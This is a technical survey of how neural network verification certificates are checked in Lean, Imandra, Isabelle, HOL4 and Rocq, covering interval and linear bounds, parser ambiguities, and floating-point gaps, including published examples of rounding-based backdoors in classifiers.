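*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for defining, training and verifying neural networks in Lean. The first version appeared in February 2026. Two of its authors also work on α,β-CROWN. TorchLean's checker for bound certificates recomputes the bounds in Lean and compares them with those in the certificate file.

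### An interval for every operation

TorchLean represents a network as a graph of operations, each using the results of earlier ones. The earlier example network, whose output is |x|, has four nodes: the input x, the weighted sums b₁ = x and b₂ = −x, the ReLU outputs f₁ and f₂, and their sum y.

Interval bound propagation starts from the range of the input and works forward through the network. It finds the largest value of a weighted sum as the Farkas test does, using the upper bounds of variables with positive weights and the lower bounds of the rest. For the smallest value, it swaps the upper and lower bounds. TorchLean's *Verification*, a page of the project's guide, gives the example 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5, with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 2. The lower bound is 0 − 4 + 0.5 = −3.5 and the upper bound is 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of an interval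 gives the new interval.

The query about the example network asks for y between 1.5 and 2. These are the intervals for the whole input range and for its two halves:

| Value | x from −1 to 1 | x from −1 to 0 | x from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ | −1 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 |
| b₂ | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 |
| f₁ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 1 |
| f₂ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0 |
| y | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

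On the whole range, the bound y ≤ 2 is too weak to exclude 1.5. It is loose because interval arithmetic ignores that both neurons depend on the same x, and the output could reach 2 only if x were both 1 and −1. On each half of the range, one neuron is always 0, so the bound tightens to y ≤ 1, which excludes 1.5. A certificate can therefore use the two halves as leaves, provided the checker confirms that together they cover the whole range.

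### Linear functions instead of intervals

Some certificates enclose each value between two linear functions of the network's input. For a weighted sum, this loses nothing. For a ReLU neuron whose weighted sum b lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the upper function is the straight line between the two ends of the ReLU curve:

f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l)

In the example, b₁ and b₂ both lie between −1 and 1, so f₁ ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 and f₂ ≤ −0.5x + 0.5. Adding these linear bounds cancels the x terms and gives y ≤ 1 for every x from −1 to 1, which settles the query without a split.

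The Imandra checker needed a split for the same query because its equations and bounds allow f₁ = f₂ = 0.75 at x = 0. The two lines exclude this assignment because they limit both values to at most 0.5 there.

The lower function has the form f ≥ αb, where the verifier can choose any α from 0 to 1 for each neuron. The choice matters when a later operation subtracts the neuron's output. For example, the output x − ReLU(x) is never above 0. For x between −1 and 1, α = 0 gives only the upper bound 1, while α = 1 gives x − x = 0, which is exact. α,β-CROWN is built to optimise these values for thousands of neurons at once.

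*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the search. If the bounds don't settle a property on some region, the verifier splits the region and tries again on the parts. It can handle tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. The checker needs only the final regions, the values of α and the bounds.

### How TorchLean checks a certificate

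The certificate is a JSON file. For each node, it contains an interval and, where the verifier used them, the coefficients of the linear functions and the values of α. TorchLean reads the file, rounds its numbers to a fixed grid, and recomputes the bounds of each node from those of its parents, the nodes whose results it uses. George and colleagues give three conditions for accepting the file:

1. The bounds in the file match the recomputed bounds after rounding.
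2. The bounds of a node's parents come before the node's own.
3. The type of each operation and the dimensions of its result agree with the graph.

The second condition prevents circular arguments, in which two nodes' bounds each depend on the other. Once every node has passed, the checker tests whether the property follows from the bounds on the output. In the example, it tests whether the upper bound of y is below 1.5. For a classifier, which assigns a score to each class, it is enough that the lower bound of the correct class's score is above the upper bounds of all the other scores.

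Recomputation catches wrong bounds on hidden neurons, which the Imandra checker accepts as part of the query. If the file had wrongly capped f₁ at 0.5, TorchLean would find that f₁ can be as large as 1 and reject the file.

The checker can't detect a mistake in the graph. To test queries from the verification competition, George and colleagues used a Python script to convert the network and the property into TorchLean's format, and the checker would not detect an error in that script. The project's README, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, similarly warns that when a network is imported from Python, the checks apply to the imported graph and don't prove that it matches the original program.

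Users who define their network in Lean avoid part of this problem. George and colleagues proved that, for a restricted class of programs, translating a program into a graph preserves its results for all inputs. They leave a proof for arbitrary TorchLean programs to future work.

### Leaves that cover the input region

For a certificate with several leaves, the checker repeats the steps above on each one. It also checks that every leaf lies inside the original input region and that the leaves together cover it.

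Without the coverage check, a certificate could omit inputs that violate the property. If the forbidden outputs ran from 0.5 to 2, for example, x = 0.5 would be a violation. A certificate with the leaves −0.4 to 0 and 0 to 0.4 would correctly show that y is at most 0.4 on each. Only the coverage check would detect that no leaf contains x = 0.5.

With one input, a program can check coverage by sorting the leaves and looking for gaps. With several inputs, the leaves are boxes, and gaps between them are harder to find. If the certificate records the cuts that produced the boxes, coverage is as easy to prove as it was for Imandra's splits on a single variable.

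A certificate can also label each ReLU neuron as inactive (−1), undecided (0) or active (1). When a neuron is active or inactive, the checker uses its exact function instead of the two lines. The checker accepts "inactive" only if the neuron's interval has no positive values, and "active" only if it has no negative ones. In the example, both neurons are undecided on the whole range. On the left half, neuron 1 is inactive and neuron 2 is active.

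A label therefore can't add an assumption of its own, which keeps the format safe but limits it. Marabou can split on a neuron deep inside the network without dividing the input region. In TorchLean's format, the leaves are parts of the input region, so they would have to be small enough for the intervals to determine whether the neuron is active. This may be practical with five inputs, but a 784-pixel image could require an enormous number of leaves.

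### Does a match after rounding prove the bound?

Two programs rarely produce identical floating-point results, because they may add the same numbers in a different order. Rounding the results to a grid makes them comparable, but two numbers that round to the same value may still differ, and the difference may be in the unsafe direction.

Suppose the grid has a spacing of 0.001, a network's largest output is 1.0004, and the forbidden outputs start at 1.0002, so the query is SAT. A certificate might claim that the output is at most 0.9996. The checker recomputes the bound as 1.0004, rounds both numbers to 1.000 and finds a match. If it then tests the property with either the certificate's bound or the rounded value, it confirms a false UNSAT.

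Such errors can also grow. If a later neuron adds 100 values whose upper bounds are each too low by almost 0.001, the upper bound on the sum can be too low by almost 0.1. A finer grid makes these errors smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

Alongside a sketch of the checker's code, George and colleagues describe a different comparison, in which a bound in the file may be looser than the recomputed one but not tighter. This rule would reject the claim of 0.9996 and accept a claim of 1.2, which is weaker than necessary but true. Matching after rounding would accept 0.9996 and reject 1.2. They don't explain how the two rules fit together. Only the one-sided rule is sound, and only if the recomputed bounds are correct.

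A simpler repair would be for the checker to use its own recomputed bounds for all later nodes and for the property. The comparison would then help find bugs in the verifier, but the checker's answer wouldn't depend on it.

### What Lean has proved and what it has only run

TorchLean's documentation distinguishes three kinds of claim. "Proved" means that Lean has a theorem. "Checked" means that a program written in Lean recomputed or validated something. "Assumed" means that the user has to trust a component outside Lean.

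The main theorem about intervals is in the first category. It makes three assumptions:

- The inputs lie in their intervals.
- Each node's value follows from its parents' values by the rule for its operation.
- Each node's interval follows from its parents' intervals by the corresponding interval rule.

The conclusion is that every value lies in its interval. The proof goes through the nodes in order. At each node, the result is already proved for the parents, so the proof only needs the soundness of the rule for that node's operation. A second theorem shows that TorchLean's own functions for evaluating a graph and propagating intervals meet these assumptions, so the computed intervals enclose the computed values.

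The theorems cover only some operations. TorchLean uses looser bounds for the others or leaves them out of its strongest results. For linear bounds, the paper states soundness for a single ReLU neuron: if α is between 0 and 1 and the label agrees with the interval, the two lines enclose the ReLU curve. According to the TorchLean guide, the Lean proofs can extend these local checks to a whole graph that uses only supported operations.

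George and colleagues also state the theorem a user would most want, that the network has the property if the checker accepts a certificate. They call this the intended form of the result, and their summary table lists certificate checking as "checked", with a proved core. The interval theorem doesn't establish this result, because it requires each interval to follow from the rule, and a match after rounding doesn't guarantee that. TorchLean's certificate checker is therefore not yet formally verified in the sense that the Imandra checker and the checker for binarized networks are.

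Floating-point arithmetic leaves a second gap. George and colleagues use real numbers as the reference for their theorems, and the interval rule for weighted sums is sound for real numbers. But in double-precision arithmetic, rounding can make an upper bound slightly too low. Lean's kernel also can't reason about the built-in floating-point numbers without extra assumptions, because their operations run outside its logic.

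TorchLean remedies this, at least for 32-bit numbers, with a bit-level model of floating-point arithmetic written in Lean itself. For addition, multiplication and several other basic operations, George and colleagues proved that the result equals the exact real result, correctly rounded, as long as no value overflows. Their interval arithmetic, built on this model, rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and they proved that each operation encloses the true result. They also report a proof for the interval evaluation of a small class of ReLU networks.

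The competition experiments used the built-in double-precision numbers instead. The paper calls the results "Lean-verified", but in TorchLean's own terms they are "checked". The rounding errors are probably far too small to change any answer, but no theorem guarantees this.

### What the experiments measured

George and colleagues ran TorchLean on 30 queries from the competition's MNIST_FC benchmark. They give one time for each method, without stating whether it is the time per query or for all 30:

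| Where the computation ran | Method | UNSAT answers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Intervals | 0 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | Linear functions | 6 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | Linear functions with imported α values | 6 | 14.21 s |
| Outside Lean, ordinary processor | α-CROWN | 13 | 8.39 s |
| Outside Lean, graphics processor | α-CROWN | 13 | 7.67 s |

Intervals alone settled none of the queries. Importing optimised values of α made the Lean run faster but didn't settle any more queries. George and colleagues suggest that further progress needs either splits or tighter bounds on the hidden neurons.

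The paper doesn't give the sizes of these networks. The MNIST_FC networks in PICID's test had 512 to 1,024 neurons, so they are probably much larger than the ones in the Imandra test.

The results in the two α-CROWN rows are unchecked. George and colleagues state that such answers count only after the Lean checker has replayed the exported bounds, and they don't report replaying them. At least seven of the 13 UNSAT answers therefore depend on the outside program. The values of α were imported from outside, but the paper reports no experiment in which Lean checked a complete α,β-CROWN certificate with several leaves.

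Lean did replay exported bounds in a smaller experiment. The network classifies 8 × 8-pixel images of digits and has 64 inputs, ten outputs and no hidden neurons. The property was that changing each input by at most 0.02 doesn't change the predicted digit. The classifier was right on 349 of 360 test images, and the checker confirmed the property for 318. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average. The experiment shows that the process works from start to finish, but it provides little evidence about harder cases because the network has no ReLU neurons.

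The classifier may also be robust on some of the other images, because the test compares separate bounds for each score. In the guide's example, the input x is between 0 and 1, and the scores are x and x − 0.1. The first score is always higher by 0.1. But its lower bound is 0 and the upper bound of the second score is 0.9, so the test fails.

A third experiment suggests how slow the bit-level arithmetic is. In one stage of designing a neural controller, a program searches for states in which the controller violates a stability condition, then adjusts the networks. A small version of this stage took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with the bit-level model, roughly 80,000 times as long. The task was not certificate checking, and the two versions differ in more than their arithmetic, but the slowdown helps explain why George and colleagues used the built-in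 numbers for the competition queries.

### Recomputing bounds or testing one sum

At each leaf, the Imandra checker tests a single weighted sum, whereas TorchLean recomputes bounds through the whole network. The difference in arithmetic is modest, at least for intervals. For an ACAS Xu network, checking a Farkas vector that uses every equation takes one multiplication for each of the roughly 13,000 weights, while interval propagation takes two, one for the lower bound and one for the upper.

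Linear functions require more computation because each bound has a constant and a coefficient for every network input. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so each bound consists of six numbers instead of one, and the number of multiplications rises to about 156,000. For a 784-pixel image, each bound consists of 785 numbers.

The number of leaves may matter more than the work per leaf. A bound certificate can express only what the checker's rules can recompute, whereas a Farkas vector can express any linear argument the verifier finds. If the verifier adopts a better way to bound some operation, either the checker needs a new rule and a new soundness proof, or the verifier has to split further, which adds leaves. The example needed no splits because the straight lines above the ReLU curve were enough to settle it.

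Bound certificates also include intervals that the checker doesn't need, since it can compute them all from the input region alone. The useful parts are the leaves and the values of α, which took a search to find. A certificate for the example with intervals could be just the number 0, the point at which to cut the input range.

The two approaches can also be combined. The developers of NY, a verifier published on GitHub, describe certificates that justify a CROWN bound with Farkas multipliers written as exact fractions. This is their own description, with no independent test behind it, but the idea is easy to reproduce by hand. For the example network, take the two lines above the ReLU curves and the bound y ≥ 1.5, and add half of each of the equations x − b₁ = 0 and −x − b₂ = 0 and all of f₁ + f₂ − y = 0:

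(0.5b₁ + 0.5 − f₁) + (0.5b₂ + 0.5 − f₂) + (y − 1.5) + 0.5(x − b₁) + 0.5(−x − b₂) + (f₁ + f₂ − y) = −0.5

The first three brackets can't be negative at a solution and the last three are 0, so there is no solution. The checker verifies one sum instead of recomputing the linear functions, with no rounding and no split. It still has to confirm that the two lines lie above the ReLU curve. That depends on b₁ and b₂ staying between −1 and 1, so the checker needs correct intervals for both.

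## What remains trusted, and how far it can be reduced

An accepted certificate rules out forbidden outputs of a running network only if six things are right: the wording of the theorem, the prover, the program that runs the check, the parser that reads the query, the translation of the network into that query, and the match between the mathematical network and the deployed one. The systems differ in which of these they leave to trust:

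| Layer | Imandra checker | PICID with Carcara | PICID with Isabelle replay | Binarized checker | TorchLean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | The query has no solution (trees without lemmas) | None | The query has no solution | The formula in the file has no solution | Interval rules are sound, but no theorem about accepted files |
| Prover | Imandra with its automation | None | Isabelle's kernel | HOL4's kernel | Lean's kernel |
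| Running program | Imandra's runtime or an OCaml compiler, plus Zarith | Carcara and the Rust compiler | The software that runs Isabelle | Machine code from a verified compiler | Lean's compiler and built-in floating point |
| Parser for the query | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Covered by the theorem | Trusted |
| Encoding | Marabou, including preprocessing | PICID, including preprocessing | PICID, including preprocessing | Conversion to bits and thresholds | Python import script |
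| Deployed network | Rounds, unlike the query | Rounds, unlike the query | Rounds, unlike the query | Computes the same counts | Rounds; a 32-bit model covers some operations |
| Published size | Farkas proof: nearly 200 lines | Carcara: much smaller than PICID | – | – | – |

Size is a poor measure of trust here, because Imandra checks the 200 lines of the Farkas proof and nobody has to trust them.

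### How many checkers have a soundness proof?

Isac and colleagues write in the PICID paper that, to the best of their knowledge, only one checker for neural network certificates has been formally verified. They mean the Imandra checker, which Komendantskaya also calls the first of its kind. The claim holds for ReLU networks but is too broad as worded, because the checker for binarized networks also has a soundness theorem. The PICID paper describes that system, under related work, as producing and reliably checking certificates. One could also count cake_lpr, the verified checker for plain clauses.

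TorchLean's checker does not count as formally verified, because no theorem yet covers the files it accepts. Rocq-NN-Roll is formally verified, but it decides the property itself instead of checking another program's certificate. Isabelle's replay doesn't need a verified checker, because each successful run produces a theorem.

### The statement matters more than the proof

People don't have to read a machine-checked proof, but they still have to read the theorem it proves. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) takes this division of labour unusually far. Generative AI helped write the formal proofs in Rocq, and Murray audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements. It doesn't matter who or what wrote the proofs, because Rocq's kernel checks them. The axioms need an audit because the kernel accepts them without proof. The axioms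 Murray adds all concern standard properties of spectral norms, which measure how much a matrix can stretch a vector.

The Imandra theorem is fairly easy to audit because its conclusion uses only a matrix product, a comparison with bounds and the definition of ReLU. A theorem from Isabelle's replay is harder to audit because it contains the whole query. For an ACAS Xu network, the query includes about 13,000 weights, too many to compare with the network by eye.

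A theorem's hypotheses need as much attention as its conclusion. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents a program that tests whether a classifier's answer is robust, meaning that no input within a distance ε of the original gets a different class. The program is written and verified in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The theorem assumes that the output vector given to the program is exactly N(v), the network's real-number output for the input v. In practice the vector comes from a floating-point run and differs slightly from N(v), so the hypothesis is false and the theorem doesn't apply to v.

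### Kernels and automation

Imandra users have to trust more automation than users of a prover with a small kernel, such as Isabelle, HOL4 or Lean. In the output printed in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, the simplifier reduces the last goal to "true" and lists the lemmas it used. That list helps a person follow the proof, but it doesn't give the elementary steps a second program would need to recheck it. Users therefore have to trust the simplifier and the induction procedure. Dafny users similarly have to trust the SMT solver that Dafny relies on.

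This risk is probably small for the Imandra checker, because a prover bug would do harm only if it hid a real mistake in the checker, and the main arguments are short enough to verify on paper. Repeating the proof in a prover with a kernel would be the most direct remedy. Isabelle already has versions of the Farkas lemma to build on, but the lemmas about lists, bounds and splits would need new proofs.

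More than one prover can replay at least part of PICID's certificates. This offers another kind of protection, because a bug in one kernel would be unlikely to affect the others in the same way. Isac and colleagues note that existing tools translate a subset of Alethe's rules for Rocq and for Lambdapi, another proof checker.

### From a proved function to a running program

A theorem about a function applies to a program only if the program computes that function. When Imandra's checker runs as OCaml code, the user trusts the translation to OCaml, the compiler and Zarith, which relies on GMP, a large library written in C and assembly. A bug in GMP's multiplication could make a positive total look negative.

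Evaluating the checker inside a kernel would remove the translation and compilation of the checker from the trusted base. The kernel would perform every multiplication and comparison as a logical inference. It would still depend on a compiler and a processor, but the user already trusts both because the same kernel accepted the soundness theorem.

Kernel evaluation is slow. After minimisation, an average ACAS Xu certificate from Marabou has about 53,000 vectors. If every vector used every equation, the sums would take about 700 million multiplications, which is about two hours at 10 microseconds each or 19 hours at 100 microseconds. These speeds are guesses, and many vectors use fewer equations, but the estimate shows why kernel evaluation suits small or especially important queries. Developers can speed up a kernel by giving it built-in arithmetic. Lean's kernel calls GMP for large natural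 numbers, which puts GMP back into the trusted base.

The checker for binarized networks uses verified compilation, which removes the need for most of this trust. The remaining trusted parts are a model of the processor, the operating system and the routines that read files.

Moving the Imandra checker to CakeML looks feasible. Its main function takes up only 15 printed lines, although it calls several helper functions, and CakeML already has integers of unlimited size that can be used to build fractions. The proof would take the most work, because the existing one depends on Imandra's automation.

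### One line of text, two answers

The parser seems like the least interesting layer, but it can reverse an answer. Consider this query:

x = 0.1,  y = 0.2,  x + y ≤ 0.3

If the parser reads the numbers as decimals, the sum is exactly 0.3 and the query is SAT. If it first replaces each number by the nearest double-precision value, the query is UNSAT, even though all later arithmetic is exact. With the nearest 32-bit values, it is SAT again:

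| Reading | x | y | Exact sum | Limit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | SAT |
| Double precision | 0.10000000000000000555… | 0.20000000000000001110… | 0.30000000000000001665… | 0.29999999999999998889… | UNSAT |
| 32-bit | 0.10000000149… | 0.20000000298… | 0.30000000447… | 0.30000001192… | SAT |

In the form that the Imandra checker uses, the query has a variable s for the sum, with the equation x + y − s = 0 and the bound s ≤ 0.3. The vector (−1) gives −x − y + s. Under the decimal reading, the largest value of this expression is 0, so the leaf test correctly fails. Under the double-precision reading, it is about −2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the test passes. The soundness theorem would still hold, because the query that reached the checker has no solution, but that query differs from the one the user wrote.

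Neither reading is always right, because a query can contain both weights that a network file stores in binary and limits that a person wrote in decimal.

The simplest fix is to write each weight as an exact fraction. For example, the 32-bit number nearest to 0.1 is 13,421,773/134,217,728. The files would be longer, but every parser would have to produce the same value.

Such small differences matter only when a refutation has almost no margin. Both leaves of the earlier |x| example had a total of −0.5, and altering a few constants in the eighth decimal place can't change its sign. A large network has thousands of constants, so their errors can add up. A checker could cover both readings by storing each constant as a narrow interval and computing the largest possible total over the intervals, though this would need a new soundness proof for the leaf test.

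The verification competition had a more ordinary parser problem. Ladner and colleagues explain that VNN-LIB 1.0, its language for properties, had neither a well-defined syntax nor a standard parser, so each team wrote its own and the tools accepted slightly different languages. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar, strict typing, and parsers for several programming languages. Every benchmark in that year's main track had a version in the new format. Shared parsers make disagreements between tools less likely, but a bug in one could affect many tools at once.

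A verified parser would rule out such a bug. The checker for binarized networks has a verified parser in the sense that its theorem is about the contents of the input file. Verifying this parser was easier than it would be for ReLU networks, because the file contains only whole numbers and a few kinds of constraint. An ONNX file stores a network in a nested binary format with many kinds of operation, so its parser would be much harder to verify.

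Developers could limit the work by verifying only the query parser. The Imandra theorem holds for every proof tree, so a misread tree can make the checker reject a valid certificate but can't make it accept a false UNSAT result.

### Who writes the query?

A perfect parser doesn't help if the file describes the wrong network. This can happen when the untrusted program also writes the statement to be checked, as Marabou and PICID do. In the Imandra system, Marabou writes the matrix, the bounds and the ReLU constraints in the certificate, as well as the tree. PICID writes the problem file that Carcara compares with the certificate.

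A safer design would use a separate program to build the query directly from the network and the property. That program could be small, because it would only write down equations and the property's bounds. The certificate would then have to justify whatever Marabou's preprocessing adds. Many of those additions are tighter bounds, which PICID can already derive with the steps it uses for lemmas. Removing or merging variables would need further steps.

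A theorem about the network function would go further and make the encoding part of the proof. Tobler and colleagues have such a theorem. They define a network in Dafny as a list of matrices, with ReLU after every layer except the last, and their theorem is about the output of that function, with no intermediate query.

The method needs very little information about the network. For each pair of classes, it computes a Lipschitz bound L, which limits how fast the difference between their scores can change as the input moves. If the leading score exceeds every other score by more than L × ε, using the L for that pair, then every input within distance ε of the original gets the same class.

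Suppose a classifier gives its first class the score ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x| and its second class the score 0. The method multiplies one bound per layer, here √2 × √2 = 2. At x = 0.5, the first class leads by 0.5, so the program certifies any ε below 0.25. The scores are equal only at x = 0, which is 0.5 away. The bound is twice as large as necessary because the method doesn't account for the fact that only one neuron is active at a time.

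Verifying such a program brings a substantial benefit. Tobler and colleagues found bugs in an earlier, unverified certifier by Leino and colleagues. In one test, they repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The unverified certifier then computed Lipschitz bounds that were far too small and reported that the network was both correct and robust on 98.42% of 10,000 test images at ε = 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found misclassified inputs within that distance for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

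To prove the stronger theorem, they use a narrower method. The program handles only robustness, in one type of network, and often fails to certify a robust answer. Exact arithmetic also makes it slow to prepare. According to Murray, computing the bound for the first layer of one image classifier takes tens of hours, though the program needs to do this only once.

For general properties, the query-based systems still need the linking theorem between network and query.

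### The network that runs

Even a proof about the network function treats the network as a function on real numbers, whereas the deployed program rounds after almost every operation, and its result can depend on the order in which it adds numbers. Exact arithmetic in the checker can't remove this difference, because it makes the check more faithful to the real-number network, not to the program.

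Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks to exploit the difference. Their simplest device is a neuron that computes

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

from left to right. The exact answer is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so the result is 0. Double precision gives 1. They attached this neuron to an image classifier so that a result of 0 makes the classifier give wrong answers. The modified network was right on 98.11% of test images in double precision and on 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

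A verifier that uses exact arithmetic could correctly prove that the real-number version of the network is robust, and an exact checker could correctly accept the certificate, but the network would still fail on almost every image when it ran in 32-bit arithmetic.

Other versions depend on the order of addition. One network scored 0.11% when the PyTorch library processed images one at a time on a GPU, and 98.11% in batches of ten. With the Flux library on a CPU, the results were reversed. A user could therefore change the network's behaviour by changing the batch size, which seems to affect only speed.

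Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on networks with deliberate backdoors. All eight missed the precision-based attack and the hardest order-based attack, although the order-based one didn't trigger in any of the environments tested. Because the backdoors were deliberate, the results don't show that ordinary networks often change their answers in this way. The results matter most when a user downloads a network from someone with a reason to cheat.

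Verified robustness certifiers have the same weakness. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reported misclassified inputs inside the certified radius of unaltered test images. Murray later attacked the formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues, using three image classifiers from its original evaluation. That certifier was a harder target because it computes exactly and its loose Lipschitz bounds might have been enough to cover the network's rounding errors.

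Murray searched near the boundary between two classes and collected 30 false certificates for each classifier, at tiny distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The search found no false certificates when it started from ordinary test images and used the distances that are normal for these classifiers.

Murray then changed the classifiers by adding a constant of a million or more to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in real arithmetic, but 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 3.14 and subtracting it again gives 3.125. The Lipschitz bounds don't depend on added constants, so the certifier treated the changed networks almost exactly like the originals.

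| Changed classifier | Images with a false certificate | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are minimums, since the search may have missed some examples. The networks also looked normal. The MNIST classifier's accuracy, for example, fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The examples show what can happen when a user applies the theorem to a kind of network it doesn't cover. They don't contradict the theorem, because Tobler and colleagues had warned that floating-point problems remained outside it.

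### When is a violation real?

The verification competition has to decide what counts as a violation when real and rounded results differ. In earlier years, the organisers let a counterexample miss the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem. One tool could correctly prove the original property while another found an accepted counterexample to the relaxed one.

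The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the original constraints exactly. The organisers then run the network in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and classify the output:

- If it satisfies the violation's constraints exactly, the counterexample is correct and can count against tools that answered UNSAT.
- If it satisfies them only within 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but other tools lose nothing.

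This rule protects tools from losing points over harmless rounding differences, but a tool can still be penalised for a correct UNSAT answer. Suppose the forbidden outputs start at 1.5 and the network's largest real-number output is just below that. If ONNX Runtime rounds it up to 1.5, the organisers will accept the violation and penalise a tool that proved the property for real numbers. An exact certificate would not help, because the competition's final test runs the network in floating point. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call the rule a compromise.

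### Putting rounding into the theorem

Murray's remedy is to require a larger lead between the scores. The real-number test requires the lead to exceed L × ε. The new test requires

lead > L × ε + E₁ + E₂

where E₁ bounds the effect of rounding at the original input and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε. A proof in Rocq shows that an answer which passes is robust for the floating-point network. The new certifier rejected all the false certificates that Murray had found, and it certified nothing on the changed networks at the usual distances.

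The extra terms also exclude some answers that the real-number test would certify. Murray measured this cost for six networks and then reduced it by running each network in double precision as well, which gives tighter bounds on the rounding errors:

| Share of test inputs certified | Real-number test | Rounding included | With extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
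| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

CIFAR-10 loses far more than the others. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture but loses little, so network size can't be the reason. Murray attributes the loss to the task, because CIFAR-10 inputs are very large compared with the changes the certificate has to cover, which makes the rounding bounds large too. With 16-bit arithmetic, the method certifies nothing on any of the networks.

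The theorem's assumptions about floating-point arithmetic must also match the arithmetic used to run the network. Murray assumes standard rounding, including for extremely small numbers. TensorFlow's 32-bit code replaces such numbers with zero, so Murray ran the networks in a separate program that follows the assumptions. An extension of the theory covers TensorFlow's behaviour, but it has been worked out only on paper.

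Tobler and colleagues verified the program that runs, but for a real-number network. Murray's theorem covers the floating-point network but not the program, which is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The program's real-number part gives exactly the same results as the verified certifier on three networks, and Murray audited the rest of the code. Generating the program from the Rocq proof would close this gap, but Murray leaves that to future work.

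Certificates based on Farkas vectors could account for rounding in a similar way. For each weighted sum that the network computes, add a variable e for the rounding error, with bounds −δ and δ. ReLU itself doesn't round, so its constraint can stay as it is. In the right leaf of the |x| example, the Farkas vector uses three equations that describe weighted sums, each with a multiplier of 1. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the total would rise from −0.5 to −0.499997, and the leaf would still pass. (The bounds on the hidden neurons would also have to allow for rounding, which would raise the total slightly more.)

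The Imandra soundness theorem already covers such a query, because the new variables are ordinary variables with bounds. The missing piece is a proof that δ is large enough and that no number overflows. For a sum of n products, a standard choice is

δ = nu/(1 − nu) × (the largest possible sum of the products' absolute values)

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit arithmetic. This bound holds whatever the order of addition, so it would also cover changes in batch size. For the neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, δ is about 6. The query would then allow any result from −5 to 7, including the 0 that triggers the backdoor, and a certificate that relied on the result being 1 would fail.

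None of the checkers compared here includes these variables, so nobody knows how much they would slow down a verifier. They would also make some true properties impossible to prove. If the real-number network avoids the forbidden outputs by a margin smaller than the rounding bound, the wider query has solutions that no actual run produces, and the verifier can no longer return UNSAT.
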